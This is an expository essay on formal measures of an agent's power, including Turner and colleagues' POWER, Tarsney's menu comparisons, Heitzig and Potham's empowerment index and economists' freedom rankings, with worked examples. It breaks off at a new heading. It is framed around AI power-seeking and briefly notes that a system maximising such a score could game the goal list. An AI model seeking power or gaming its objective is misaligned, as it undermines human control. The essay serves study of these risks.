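# Comparing power without fixing one distribution over goals

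## Why a ranking of power depends on which goals are counted

In artificial intelligence research, and in the decision theory it draws on, an agent's power is usually its ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Philosophers call this the dispositional view of power, because it counts what the agent could bring about, whether or not it tries. Money gives a person power because it helps with almost anything the person might want to do. A physically restrained person has little power, because restraint gets in the way of most plans. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) starts from these two examples and defines the idea mathematically.

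Two worries about AI have created a demand for a precise way to compare power: an AI system might amass power, and people might lose it through many small handovers, each unremarkable on its own (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026, *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*). Noticing either one requires a way to tell that an agent has more power in one situation than in another.

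An agent and its surroundings don't determine which goals to count, so whoever measures power has to list the goals and decide how much each one counts. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) measures a person's power by how well they could attain each goal on a list of possible goals if they pursued it. Someone who can choose among k goals and be sure of attaining the chosen one scores log₂ k bits. Suppose one room has a piano, another has an oven, and the list contains "make music" and "bake bread". Each room lets its occupant attain one goal, so both score log₂ 1 = 0. If "make music" is split into "play Bach" and "play jazz", the piano room scores one bit and the oven room still scores zero, even though neither room has changed.

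Heitzig and Potham require the score to ignore the names of goals so that none gets special treatment, but this rule takes the list of goals as given. Treating the goals equally is also a way of weighting them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that the score involves no belief about which goal the person holds, but they also show that a probability calculation that starts with equal odds on every listed goal gives the same sum.

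### Goals, policies and menus

Turner and colleagues work with a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts over time. The world is in one of finitely many states. At each step the agent takes an action, and the current state and action determine the probability of each possible next state. A policy specifies an action for every state. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and the agent receives that number each time it is in that state. In this model, the agent's goal is its reward function.

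Later rewards usually count for less. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount rate γ is a number between 0 and 1. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) gives another interpretation, in which 1 − γ is the probability at each step that the agent permanently enters a state without reward. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. An agent that collects an undiscounted reward of 1 per step, with a one-in-ten chance of ending after each step, has the same expected total.

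The optimal value of a state, for a given reward function, is the largest expected discounted total reward that any policy can achieve from that state. Turner and colleagues defined POWER as the average of optimal value over many reward functions, with some corrections.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) uses a simpler setting, the decision tree. Some nodes of the tree are choices, others are chance events with fixed probabilities, and every path ends in one of finitely many outcomes. A strategy says what the agent does at each choice node, possibly by randomising. Once the strategy is fixed, the outcome depends only on chance, so each strategy yields a lottery, which is a probability distribution over the final outcomes. The agent's menu is the set of all lotteries it can bring about from a given situation. For Tarsney, an agent has more power when it can bring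 about a wider range of lotteries, so comparing power depends heavily on what "wider" means.

The goal in a decision tree is a utility function, which assigns a number to each final outcome and none to the steps along the way. Since there are finitely many outcomes, one can always rescale the numbers to lie between 0 and 1. Optimal value is now the highest expected utility on the menu:

optimal value = the maximum, over lotteries p on the menu, of the sum over outcomes o of p(o) × u(o)

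The two settings are similar. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), a critique of the argument that AI systems will seek power, restates the model of Turner and colleagues in terms of visits. A policy determines how often, with discounting, the agent will be in each state. The policy's value is the sum of these discounted visits, each multiplied by the reward of its state. A list of discounted visits therefore plays the same role as a lottery in the tree. In both settings, the situation determines which lists are available, the goal determines the numbers to multiply them by, and optimal value is the largest total, so how well the agent can do depends on both the situation and the goal.

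Extending a measure of power from one goal to many requires a goal prior, which is a probability distribution over goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use one to measure how much a person's behaviour reveals about their goal. Their prior can represent an observer's ignorance or, where data are available, how often each goal occurs in a population. Turner and colleagues allow almost any prior, including one that puts all its probability on a single reward function. They point out that if this function gives 1 for being shut down and 0 for everything else, the shutdown state has the highest POWER. Few people would call a switched-off machine powerful, but the result follows correctly from that choice of prior.

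### Rankings with gaps

A comparison that doesn't depend on one prior over goals may have to leave some pairs of situations unranked. The vocabulary for this comes from the study of preference, where the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) builds everything from one relation, "at least as good as". For power, the relation is "gives at least as much power as". X gives strictly more power than Y if the relation holds from X to Y but not from Y to X. They give equal power if it holds in both directions, and they are incomparable if it holds in neither.

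A relation is complete if it ranks every pair. It is transitive if, whenever X gives at least as much power as Y and Y gives at least as much as Z, X also gives at least as much as Z. A relation with both properties is a total order, and a transitive relation that may leave some pairs unranked is a partial order. (Mathematicians often reserve both names for relations without ties between different items, but ties are allowed here.) For example, ranking people by height gives a total order, but ranking one person above another only if they are at least as tall and at least as heavy gives a partial order, because it leaves a tall, light person and a short, heavy person unranked.

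Transitivity can fail when comparisons that are each sensible form a cycle. The encyclopedia retells an example with three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each containing a red, a green and a blue ball. Box 1 beats box 2 because its red ball is prettier and the other two are equally pretty. Box 2 beats box 3 on the green ball alone, and box 3 beats box 1 on the blue ball alone.

Ranking situations by a single power score always produces a complete and transitive ranking, whether or not the situations differ in a way that supports one. Leaving a pair unranked requires giving up the single score, or at least no longer ranking situations by that score alone.

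An unranked pair differs from a tie because a slight improvement to one option would break a tie but can leave the pair unranked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz. Someone must choose between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. If the careers were exactly equal, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be.

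A gap in a ranking may have one correct resolution that nobody has found yet, several possible resolutions, or none. Gaps in a ranking of power mostly seem to have several possible resolutions, because any single goal prior will close them but different priors will produce different rankings.

### Strike-out and boost

Two small situations with three possible outcomes give a numerical example of the difficulty. They are a special case of a pair that Tarsney devised, for any number of outcomes, to prove a theorem about complete rankings.

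A hat holds three slips of paper, one for each of three outcomes. Someone will draw a slip, and the outcome written on it will happen. In the first situation, strike-out, the agent may remove one slip before the draw, which leaves the other two outcomes with probability 1/2 each. In the second, boost, the agent may add two slips for one outcome of its choice. The hat then holds five slips, so the chosen outcome has probability 3/5 and each of the others 1/5. Which situation gives the agent more power?

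Take any goal that does not rate all three outcomes the same. Rescale it so that the best outcome gets 1 and the worst gets 0, and write m for the number that the middle outcome gets. If the original numbers were a for the best, b for the middle and c for the worst, then m = (b − c)/(a − c). Rescaling cannot change which situation suits this goal better. (It does matter once somebody averages over goals, because a goal written in larger numbers then weighs more.)

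In strike-out the agent does best to remove the worst outcome. It gets 1 with probability 1/2 and m with probability 1/2:

strike-out: (1 + m)/2

In boost it does best to add slips for the best outcome. It gets 1 with probability 3/5, m with probability 1/5, and 0 otherwise:

boost: (3 + m)/5

Randomising would not help in either case, because the value of a mixture is an average and so cannot exceed the value of the best option in it. The first formula minus the second is (3m − 1)/10, so strike-out is better exactly when m is greater than 1/3, and boost is better when m is smaller.

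| Middle outcome, m | Strike-out | Boost | Better for this goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | boost |
| 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | neither |
| 1/2 | 0.75 | 0.70 | strike-out |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | strike-out |

At m = 0, the agent values one outcome and finds the other two equally worthless. Removing a worthless slip raises its chance of success from 1/3 to 1/2, while adding two slips for the outcome it values raises it to 3/5. At m = 1, two outcomes are equally good and one is bad. Removing the bad slip guarantees a good result, while adding two slips for a good outcome leaves a 1/5 chance of drawing the bad one. The first agent, which Tarsney calls hard to please, therefore prefers the power to promote its favourite outcome, while the second, which he calls easy to please, prefers the power to prevent the bad one.

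Both menus are symmetric in the three outcomes, so it does not matter which outcome is the favourite. Which menu is better for a goal depends only on m.

The pair also passes Raz's test for being more than a tie. If boost is improved slightly, so that the chosen outcome has probability 0.61 and the others 0.195 each, it becomes better for every goal in question, by 0.01 − 0.005m. Yet an agent with m = 1 still gets 1 from strike-out and only 0.805 from the improved boost. The crossing point has moved from 1/3 to about 0.36, and there are still goals on either side of it. Some philosophers, including John Broome, attribute cases like Raz's two careers to vagueness, meaning that one of the usual relations holds but it is indeterminate which. The word "power" may be vague in that way too, but every probability in strike-out and boost is exact, and the comparison lacks a weighting of goals.

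Existing measures of power build in that weighting with little discussion. Suppose we apply Heitzig and Potham's approach to the pair, using a list of three goals of the form "get this particular outcome". A person can attain each goal with probability 1/2 in strike-out and 3/5 in boost, so boost scores higher. If the three goals instead have the form "get one of these two outcomes", the probabilities become 1 in strike-out and 4/5 in boost, so strike-out scores higher. Heitzig and Potham raise the probabilities to a power before adding them, but within each list the three probabilities are equal, so the choice of exponent cannot change either ranking.

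An older measure, called empowerment, leaves goals out altogether. It is the capacity, in bits, of the channel from an agent's actions to future states, or roughly how much the agent's choice affects what happens next. This capacity is log₂ 3 − 1 (about 0.58 bits) for strike-out and about 0.21 bits for boost, so empowerment ranks strike-out far higher, even though an agent with m = 0 does better with boost. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues object more generally that an assistant built to maximise a person's empowerment can prefer to give the person broad influence over things that matter to none of their possible goals. Dropping the goals removes the argument about how to weight them, but the resulting measure is of influence, which can differ from the ability to get what one wants.

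### Five positions

There are five main ways to respond, and they differ in how much disagreement among goals a ranking may override.

POWER ranks situations by their optimal value, averaged over a single goal prior. Unanimous dominance ranks one situation above another only if every goal in a stated class does at least as well there. Orbit majority, which Turner and colleagues introduced and Turner and Tadepalli extended to agents that do not choose optimally, considers all the versions of a goal produced by permuting the values it assigns to outcomes. It ranks one situation at least as high as another if, for every starting goal, at least as many versions favour the first as favour the second. Almost-dominance allows a ranking even when dominance sometimes fails, provided that the failures make up a small enough share of all the differences between the two options. A final approach uses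 a set of goal priors and gives each situation an interval from its lowest to its highest power value under those priors.

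## Position one: choose one distribution over goals and compute a number

The most direct way to compare situations is to pick one goal prior, work out how well the agent could do under each goal, and take the average. This gives every situation a number, so any two can be compared, including pairs like strike-out and boost that rank differently under different goals.

### What a single number allows

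A number is appealing partly because it ranks everything, and partly because it can be averaged over an action's possible results, which are often uncertain. Turner and colleagues compare two actions by the expected POWER of the states they lead to. This works because the agent chooses how to go on after it learns which state it has reached, so the average optimal value of a gamble is the average over its possible results. An ordering alone can't be averaged this way. If A gives more power than B, and B more than C, the ordering doesn't determine whether a coin toss between A and C gives more power than B.

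Numbers also allow trade-offs between people. Heitzig and Potham want an AI system to look after the power of everyone it deals with, so they combine individual scores into one score for the population. If each person has I bits of power, the population has

−log₂ of the sum over people of 2^(−ξI)

where a larger ξ gives more protection to people with little power. Take ξ = 1 and two people with one bit each, which is a free choice between two goals. If one of them loses that bit, the population's score falls however much the other gains. With three people the gains can make up for the loss, but if the two winners gain equally, each has to end up with more than two bits. Many people would dispute these rates of exchange, but nobody could even state them without a number for each person.

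The same paper then combines scores over time and risk. Its AI system is more likely to choose an action the higher the action's final score. It doesn't always choose the top-scoring action, because the score may miss some aspect of power or rest on a faulty model, and maximising it fully could exploit the error. A designer could also use the score as a constraint, for example by requiring that long-term human power never fall below its starting level. Penalising an agent for changing what it could attain usually requires a number too.

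Averaging over goals also makes computation practical. Nobody can check every goal in a large environment, but an average can be estimated from a sample. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, designed their sum over goals partly for this reason.

Economists have often done the same. Basteck and Lojkine (2026), in *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, point out that the two best-known indices of voting power, Banzhaf's and Shapley and Shubik's, are both probabilities that a voter is decisive. They also note that the numerical measures of freedom by Rommeswinkel and Sher start from a probability distribution over people's preferences.

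### POWER, term by term

For a state s and a discount rate γ, Turner and colleagues define

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over goals of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the optimal value of s, R(s) is the reward of s, and the average is over the chosen goal prior. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for starting in s, which the agent can no longer affect. A reward of 1 at every later step adds up to γ + γ² + … = γ/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns this total into an average of 1. POWER is therefore the discounted average reward per step that the agent can expect to secure from the next step on, and it lies between 0 and 1 if all rewards do.

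Turner and colleagues compute three values in a small environment where each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

No action moves the agent out of the shutdown state, so its POWER there is the average of a single draw, which is 1/2.

In the open state, the agent can stay or move to a neighbouring state and remain there. It settles wherever the reward is higher. The larger of two uniform draws averages 2/3, so the open state's POWER is 2/3.

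The remaining state also has a neighbour, but the agent can't remain there and has to come straight back. Call this the return state. The agent can have the better of the two rewards on steps 1, 3, 5 and so on, but on the steps in between it is always at home. It therefore averages 2/3 on odd steps and 1/2 on even ones, which gives

POWER(return state) = (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ)

With γ = 0.5 this is 11/18, or about 0.611.

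Most people would expect this order (shutdown, return, open), but the sizes of the gaps are also useful because they let us compare actions with uncertain outcomes. An action that leads to shutdown or the open state with equal probability has an expected POWER of 7/12, or about 0.583. At γ = 0.5, the agent has more expected POWER if it goes to the return state for certain. The two options become equal as γ approaches 1.

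All these values depend on the uniform draws. Under a prior that puts all its probability on the goal of being shut down, shutdown has a POWER of 1, and the open and return states have a POWER of 0 because the agent can't reach shutdown from either.

The formula also assumes that the agent chooses perfectly. Turner and colleagues give the example of a lottery, where some policy picks the winning ticket but it seems wrong to say that the buyer has the power to win. They therefore define a version of POWER in which the agent follows the best policy it knows about. In their example, the left state leads to two possible final states and the right state leads to three. Two of the three are hard to find, because only one of 10^(10^10) available actions leads to each. With rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and no discounting, an optimal agent has a POWER of 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right.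 An agent that hasn't found the two hidden actions has 2/3 on the left and only 1/2 on the right. So two people who agree on the distribution over goals can still rank the states differently if they make different assumptions about which policies the agent knows.

Higher POWER also doesn't mean that going to a state is optimal for most goals, because POWER is an average and a minority of goals that gain a lot can raise it. In another of their examples, one state gives access to everything that a second state does, plus one further destination. With uniform draws and γ close to 1, the first state has POWER 3/4 and the second has 2/3. But going to the second state is optimal with probability 2/3, because the first is a detour for most reward functions.

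### Is the uniform prior special?

The standard defence of uniform draws is the principle of maximum entropy. According to this principle, someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals should use the distribution that adds the least information, which is the one with the highest entropy. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and among all distributions over rewards between 0 and 1, independent uniform draws have the highest. Turner and colleagues call this prior the maximum-entropy distribution, though their main theorems don't rely on it.

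For continuous quantities, however, "most spread out" depends on the scale. A distribution that is uniform over rewards isn't uniform over their fourth roots. A defender can reply that ignorance should be uniform on the utility scale, because expected utility only makes sense on that scale. This is a fair reply to the complaint about scales, but it gives no reason to think that agents typically rate a middling outcome about halfway between the best and the worst, and an observer who knows nothing about their goals has no evidence that they do. Tarsney declines to assume that utilities are uniform or independent, because ignorance doesn't clearly justify either assumption. He grants that with both assumptions one could calculate how likely an agent is to make any particular choice.

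The objection matters less when the prior comes from data on how often people hold each goal, but no such data exist for agents that nobody has built yet.

Strike-out and boost show how much can depend on the prior. The decision tree has no rewards along the way, so the score is the average optimal value. Strike-out gives half the utility of the best outcome plus half that of the middle one. Boost gives 3/5 of the utility of the best outcome plus 1/5 of that of each of the others. If the three utilities are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the highest averages 3/4, the middle 1/2 and the lowest 1/4, so strike-out scores 0.625 and boost scores 0.600.

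Now suppose each utility is a uniform draw raised to some power. The utilities are still independent and between 0 and 1, and relabelling the outcomes still leaves the prior unchanged (it is permutation-invariant).

| Each utility is a uniform draw | Average best | Average middle | Average worst | Strike-out | Boost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| as it stands | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.625 | 0.600 |
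| squared | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0.440 |
| cubed | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.350 | 0.350 |
| to the fourth power | 0.429 | 0.143 | 0.029 | 0.286 | 0.291 |

The order reverses exactly at the cube. Raising a number between 0 and 1 to a higher power pushes it towards 0, so the later rows contain more agents who are hard to please, and these agents do better with boost. Boost's lead in the last row is small, but it grows with the skew, reaching about 9 per cent at the tenth power. The reversal also requires skew. If the three utilities are independent draws from any one distribution that is symmetric about 1/2, strike-out scores higher.

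### Goals written in larger numbers

Averaging also gives more weight to goals with a wider range of rewards, regardless of how common those goals are. Suppose that half of the goals are easy to please (m = 1) and half are hard to please (m = 0), all on a scale from 0 to 1. Strike-out then averages 0.75 and boost 0.70. Rescaling the hard-to-please goals to run from 0 to 3 changes no agent's choices, but it raises the averages to 1.25 for strike-out and 1.30 for boost, so boost now ranks higher.

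Rescaling every goal to run from 0 to 1 removes this effect, but it is also a choice of weights, because it counts the difference between the best and worst outcomes equally for every goal. The ranking of strike-out and boost still depends on the prior. After rescaling, strike-out scores 0.75 and boost 0.70 under uniform draws, while under fourth powers strike-out scores about 0.647 and boost about 0.659.

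### An index derived from axioms

Heitzig and Potham avoid the problem of ranges by using goals that a person either attains or doesn't. Each goal is a set of states, scored by the person's chance of reaching that set if they pursue it, discounted for delay. Since a chance can't exceed 1, no goal can become a "utility monster", philosophers' term for a being whose gains are so large that they outweigh everyone else's. The chances come from a model of how people actually behave, including mistakes they may make.

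The more ambitious part of their work is that they derive the formula. They list seven conditions on how a person's power may depend on these chances:

- **I1, neutrality.** Only the collection of chances matters, not which goal has which chance.
- **I2.** Power changes continuously and rises whenever any of the chances rises.
- **I3, independence.** If a goal is equally attainable in two states, that shared chance has no effect on which of the states gives more power.
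- **I4.** Adding a goal that the person has no chance of attaining changes nothing.
- **I5, reliability.** Moving some chance from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power.
- **I6.** If a delay shrinks all the chances by the same factor, the ranking of states stays the same.
- **I7, additivity.** If a person plays two games that don't affect each other, and each goal combines one goal from each game, the person's total power is the sum of their power in the two games.

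I1 to I4 imply that power is an increasing function of a sum with one term per goal. Independence does most of the work here, because it prevents the contribution of one goal from depending on the chances of the others. I5 makes each term curve upwards, so a choice between two certain outcomes counts for more than a choice between two coin tosses. I6 then leaves only one kind of term, the chance C raised to a fixed exponent ζ greater than 1. In I7 the chances of combined goals multiply, so the sums multiply too, and the function that turns products into sums is the logarithm. The result is

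individual power = log₂ of the sum over goals of C^ζ

The axioms don't settle the exponent ζ. Heitzig and Potham favour 2, mainly because of symmetry. Full control over k goals gives log₂ k bits. If each goal instead comes about with probability 1/k whatever the person does, the formula gives (1 − ζ) log₂ k. They interpret this case as nature having all the power, and suggest that its score should be as far below zero as the score for full control is above it, which requires ζ = 2. Someone who doesn't think of chance as competing with people for power has little reason to accept this convention.

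Still, the derivation is a good answer to the complaint that every formula for power is arbitrary, because anyone who accepts the framework but rejects the formula has to say which axiom is wrong.

### What neutrality leaves open

Under the neutrality axiom, a good chance of getting a cup of tea counts as much as an equal chance of staying out of prison, if both goals are on the list. A near-duplicate of a goal also counts as a separate entry, which is why splitting "make music" in two raised the piano room's score. Heitzig and Potham's only condition on the list is coverage, which requires every state to belong to at least one goal.

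To see what this leaves undecided, apply the index to strike-out and boost with a fully rational agent, no discounting and an exponent of 2. With only the three single outcomes as goals, boost is ahead, with a sum of 3 × (3/5)² = 1.08 against 3 × (1/2)² = 0.75. But one list can hold both kinds of goal. Adding the three two-outcome goals contributes 3 × 1² to strike-out and 3 × (4/5)² to boost, so the sums become 3.75 for strike-out and 3.00 for boost. (Coverage strictly requires a goal that already holds before the draw as well, but this adds 1 to every sum and changes no comparison.)

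Both lists cover all the outcomes and treat them alike, and the same axioms lead to the same formula for each, but the lists give opposite rankings. Adding just one of the two-outcome goals reverses the order, making the sums 1.75 and 1.72.

It's no accident that the list of goals and the prior over utilities can reverse the same pair. A goal with the values 1, m and 0 is worth

(1 − m) × the chance of the best outcome + m × the chance of the best or the middle outcome

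so each graded goal is a mixture of a one-outcome goal and a two-outcome goal. Putting more two-outcome goals on the list has much the same effect as choosing a prior with more easy-to-please agents.

Heitzig and Potham warn that a badly specified or manipulated list of goals can distort the score, because some goals come in many more variations than others and some are much broader. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that a robot built to maximise the score can game the choice of list.

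As one remedy, Heitzig and Potham suggest taking the goals from the AI system's model of the world, by making every state in the model a goal. But they had rejected single-state goals in 2025 because they give bad results when somebody refines the model. Suppose a person can bring about an outcome for certain, which contributes 1 to the sum. A more careful modeller then splits the outcome into "with rain" and "without rain", each with probability 1/2. With an exponent of 2, the two new goals contribute 1/4 each, or 1/2 in total, so adding the weather to the model lowers the person's measured power.

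The 2026 paper also suggests replacing the plain sum with an expected value under a prior over goals, which the AI system would update as it learned about people. This would use evidence about which goals people have and make the weights explicit.

### Other scores, other rankings

Tarsney mentions a score that needs no separate list of goals. It is the average, over every event (every set of outcomes), of the highest probability the agent can give that event. Three outcomes make eight events, including the impossible one and the certain one, and the averages are 0.6875 for strike-out and 0.65 for boost. Because the outcomes determine the events, nobody can pad the list with near-duplicates. But weighting every event equally is still a choice, and counting only single outcomes would put boost ahead.

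Ruiz-Serra and colleagues tested how far three related scores agree outside hand-picked examples. The scores were empowerment, "goal revelation" (how much an observer learns about a person's goal from what happens) and a guaranteed minimum for goal revelation, calculated from individual power. The researchers simulated 1,000 environments with 50 states each. In every state the person chose among eight actions, each of which led to one of five outcomes with randomly drawn probabilities, and each outcome counted as a goal. Empowerment and goal revelation were highest in the same state in 57.8 per cent of the environments. Goal revelation and its guaranteed minimum were highest in the same state in 41.8 per cent.

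Most of the misses were close. On average, the state with the highest guaranteed minimum was at the 96th percentile for goal revelation. The three scores measure different things, so they need not agree. But the set-up made agreement more likely, because every outcome was a goal and the person could not influence anything irrelevant. In further runs with more actions and outcomes, the rankings agreed less.

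## Position two: rank only when every goal agrees

Unanimous dominance compares situations one goal at a time instead of averaging over goals, so it needs no prior. One situation gives at least as much power as another if every goal in a stated class can be achieved at least as well from it, and strictly more if at least one can be achieved better.

### Agreement as containment

Nobody could check infinitely many goals one at a time. But if the class contains every way of assigning numbers to outcomes, a geometric test does the same job. With three outcomes, each lottery is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for getting one outcome for certain. A menu is a set of points in the triangle. Its convex hull is the set of all lotteries an agent could produce by randomising among those on the menu. The test is this:

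every goal does at least as well from menu A as from menu B exactly when the convex hull of A contains B

One half of the proof is short. If every lottery in B is a mixture of lotteries in A, then the expected utility of each lottery in B is an average of the expected utilities of lotteries in A, so it can't exceed the best of them. So A offers any agent something at least as good as what it would choose from B.

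For the other half, suppose B contains a lottery q outside the hull of A. The hull is closed, bounded and convex, so by the hyperplane separation theorem some flat surface has q on one side and the whole hull on the other. Such a surface is the set of points where a weighted sum of the probabilities equals a constant. If we use those weights as the utilities of the outcomes, flipping their signs if necessary, q has a higher expected utility than anything in A, so B is better for at least one goal. Rescaling the weights to lie between 0 and 1 preserves this ranking because the probabilities add up to 1. The same argument works in a Markov decision process, with lists of discounted visits in place of lotteries.

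The hull of strike-out consists of all lotteries that give no outcome more than 1/2. The hull of boost consists of all lotteries that give every outcome at least 1/5. Boost can put 3/5 on one outcome and strike-out can put 0 on one, so neither hull contains the other menu and the pair is unranked. The lottery that only boost offers suits goals with m = 0, and the one that only strike-out offers suits goals with m = 1.

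Changing the number of slips that boost allows shows how demanding the relation is.

| Slips added | Chosen outcome | Each other outcome | Compared with strike-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | less power, and every goal does worse |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | less power, but goals with m = 0 do equally well |
| 2 | 3/5 | 1/5 | unranked |
| 10 | 11/13 | 1/13 | unranked |
| 1,000 | 1001/1003 | 1/1003 | unranked |

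With a thousand slips, the agent can make any outcome almost certain. If m = 0, its expected utility would rise from 0.5 to 0.998. But an agent with m = 1 gets 1 from strike-out and only 0.999 from this version of boost, and that loss of 0.001 is enough to block the ranking.

### Every goal and every prior

Requiring every goal to agree is the same as requiring every prior over goals to agree. Under any prior, the average advantage of A over B is an average of its advantages under single goals, so if none of those is negative, the average isn't either. Conversely, a prior can put all its probability on one goal, so if A is at least as good as B under every prior, it is at least as good under every goal. Excluding these one-goal priors wouldn't weaken the requirement, because if B is better under one goal, it is also better under sufficiently similar goals, and a prior can spread its probability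 over all of them.

Unanimous dominance therefore keeps the rankings from the first position that hold under every prior. It also avoids two of that position's difficulties, because rescaling a goal or adding a near-duplicate can't change the ranking. For example, the piano room and the oven room are unranked, and they stay unranked when "make music" is split into two goals. But someone who controls the list can still undo a ranking by adding one goal on which the lower-ranked option does better.

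### The economists' version

Economists studying freedom of choice arrived at the same relation. In their models, a person usually picks one option from a menu, and a preference ranks the options without giving them numbers. In *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, Foster (2010) defines one menu as offering at least as much "effective freedom" as another if, for every preference the person might turn out to have, it contains an option at least as good as everything on the other menu. He first presented the idea in a 1993 workshop paper, later issued as *Notes on Effective Freedom* (2010).

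Foster's main example is Kamala, who likes Bollywood films. On some nights she wants dance scenes and no fights, and on others she wants fights and no dancing. Four films, w, x, y and z, run from mostly dancing to mostly fighting. Her two preferences rank the films in opposite orders, so they disagree on every pair of films. But both rank a menu offering w and z above one offering x and y, because w is the best film for a dancing night and z is the best for a fighting night.

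The example depends on Kamala knowing her mood before she picks a film. The economist Amartya Sen proposed a stricter relation, in which a single option on the first menu must be at least as good as everything on the second under every preference. On that test, {w, z} and {x, y} are unranked. Foster explains that Sen's version suits someone who must choose before learning which preference applies. Effective freedom usually fits better for measuring power, because the agent knows its goal when it acts and it is whoever measures the power who is uncertain about that goal.

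Adding preferences to the class can reduce the number of pairs of menus that the relation ranks. With one preference, it ranks every pair by their best options, but with every possible preference, it ranks one menu above another only if the first contains everything on the second. Kamala's two preferences are between these extremes, and adding a third under which x is her favourite film would leave {w, z} and {x, y} unranked.

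Foster connects these extremes through what he calls the effective opportunity set. An option belongs to it if, whatever the preference, the menu has something at least as good. For {w, y} this set is w, x and y, since Kamala would never miss x: on a dancing night she prefers w, and on a fighting night y. One menu dominates another exactly when its effective set contains the other's. (For lotteries, when all utility functions count, the effective set is the convex hull.)

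Counting the members of each effective set then gives a complete ranking that never contradicts the partial one. With one preference, the count ranks menus by their best option. With all possible preferences, the effective set contains only the menu's own options, so the count is the number of options. But the count also ranks menus on which the preferences disagree. The effective sets of {w, y} and {x, z} both have three members, so the two menus rank equally, although the first is better on dancing nights and the second on fighting nights.

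### Which preferences should count

Pattanaik and Xu (1990) give an axiomatic defence of ranking menus by counting their options. They assume that all menus with one option give equal freedom, that two options give more freedom than either one alone, and that adding the same new option to two menus, or removing one they share, leaves their order unchanged. Counting options, which they call the "naive principle", is the only ranking that satisfies all three conditions.

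Foster traces this result mainly to the first condition. Even with weaker versions of the other two, a ranking can only count options, perhaps up to a cap beyond which extra ones add nothing, and a cap of one makes all menus equal. Someone who has no information about the options' quality may have to accept this. But when preferences are known, it's hard to see why a menu with only a wonderful option should count as offering the same freedom as a menu with only a dismal one.

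Sen illustrates the same objection to counting with two menus. One contains a "great", a "terrific" and a "wonderful" option, and the other a "bad", an "awful" and a "dismal" one. Counting ranks them equally. If every preference in the class puts each of the first three options above each of the last three, effective freedom ranks the first menu higher, and "great" alone beats the whole second menu. If the class includes even one preference for the dismal option over everything else, the two menus are unranked. The dispute over counting therefore leads to a dispute over which preferences belong in the class.

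Pattanaik and Xu later moved towards restricting which preferences count. *On Preference and Freedom* (Pattanaik and Xu, 1998) starts from the preferences a reasonable person might have. This keeps eccentric tastes from blocking obvious comparisons, but somebody then has to decide which preferences are reasonable.

Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs (2025) use a more modest restriction in *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value*. They describe each possible life by its levels on several dimensions of welfare, such as nourishment and mobility, and assume that more is always better. One set of lives dominates another if, for every life in the second, the first contains a life that is at least as good on every dimension. This amounts to unanimity among all valuations that rise with each dimension, and it still leaves many pairs of sets unranked. They also reject ranking sets by the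 number of options, since one way of walking to work and one way of cycling arguably offer more freedom than ten ways of walking.

Restricting the class of goals can settle whether strike-out or boost ranks higher. If every goal in the class has m above 1/3, strike-out dominates, and if every goal has m below 1/3, boost does. Evidence about human tastes might justify such a restriction, but it is harder to defend for an artificial agent about which nobody knows anything. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, grants for the sake of argument that intelligence is compatible with any goal, and warns that testing a few familiar desires would project human motives onto an alien mind. Anyone who takes that warning seriously has to use the full class, and so can rank only by containment.

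### Predicting an agent with unknown goals

Tarsney defines two relations based on containment and asks what each implies about an agent's behaviour. Agents in his decision trees can randomise, so every menu equals its convex hull. Under inclusion, one situation gives more power than another if its menu contains all of the other's and something more. Under interiority, the smaller menu must lie inside the larger one without touching its boundary, so that the larger menu extends beyond it in every direction.

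The agent's goal comes from a prior that is permutation-invariant, gives every region of possible goals some probability, and gives no probability to agents that are indifferent among all outcomes. Agents toss a coin when two situations suit them equally well.

According to Proposition 1, an agent choosing between two situations is more likely than not to choose the one with more power by inclusion. The agent never does worse with the larger menu, since it contains everything on the smaller one. By the separation argument, some goal does strictly better with an added lottery, as do all goals close enough to it, and together these goals have positive probability. Agents that do equally well with either menu toss a coin. So if s is the probability of strictly preferring the larger menu, the probability of choosing it is s + (1 − s)/2, which is above one half because s is positive.

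The probability that the agent chooses the larger menu may be only just above 1/2. Suppose one menu offers outcomes 1 and 2, and another offers 1, 2 and 3. Leaving aside ties between outcomes, the third is the agent's favourite with probability 1/3. If the agent is equally likely to choose either menu when both contain its favourite, it chooses the larger one with probability 2/3. If the larger menu instead adds a hundredth outcome to a menu of ninety-nine, the probability is 0.505.

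By Proposition 2, an agent will almost certainly choose the situation with more power by interiority. The best lottery on the smaller menu lies inside the larger one, so an agent with the larger menu can move a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one, which improves the result unless the agent is indifferent. For example, an untouched draw from the hat, with probability 1/3 for each outcome, lies inside strike-out's menu, and strike-out is better by (1 + m)/6 for every goal.

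The first proof assumes only that no region of goals is left out, and the second assumes only that the agent cares about something, so neither uses permutation invariance.

### Survival and free information

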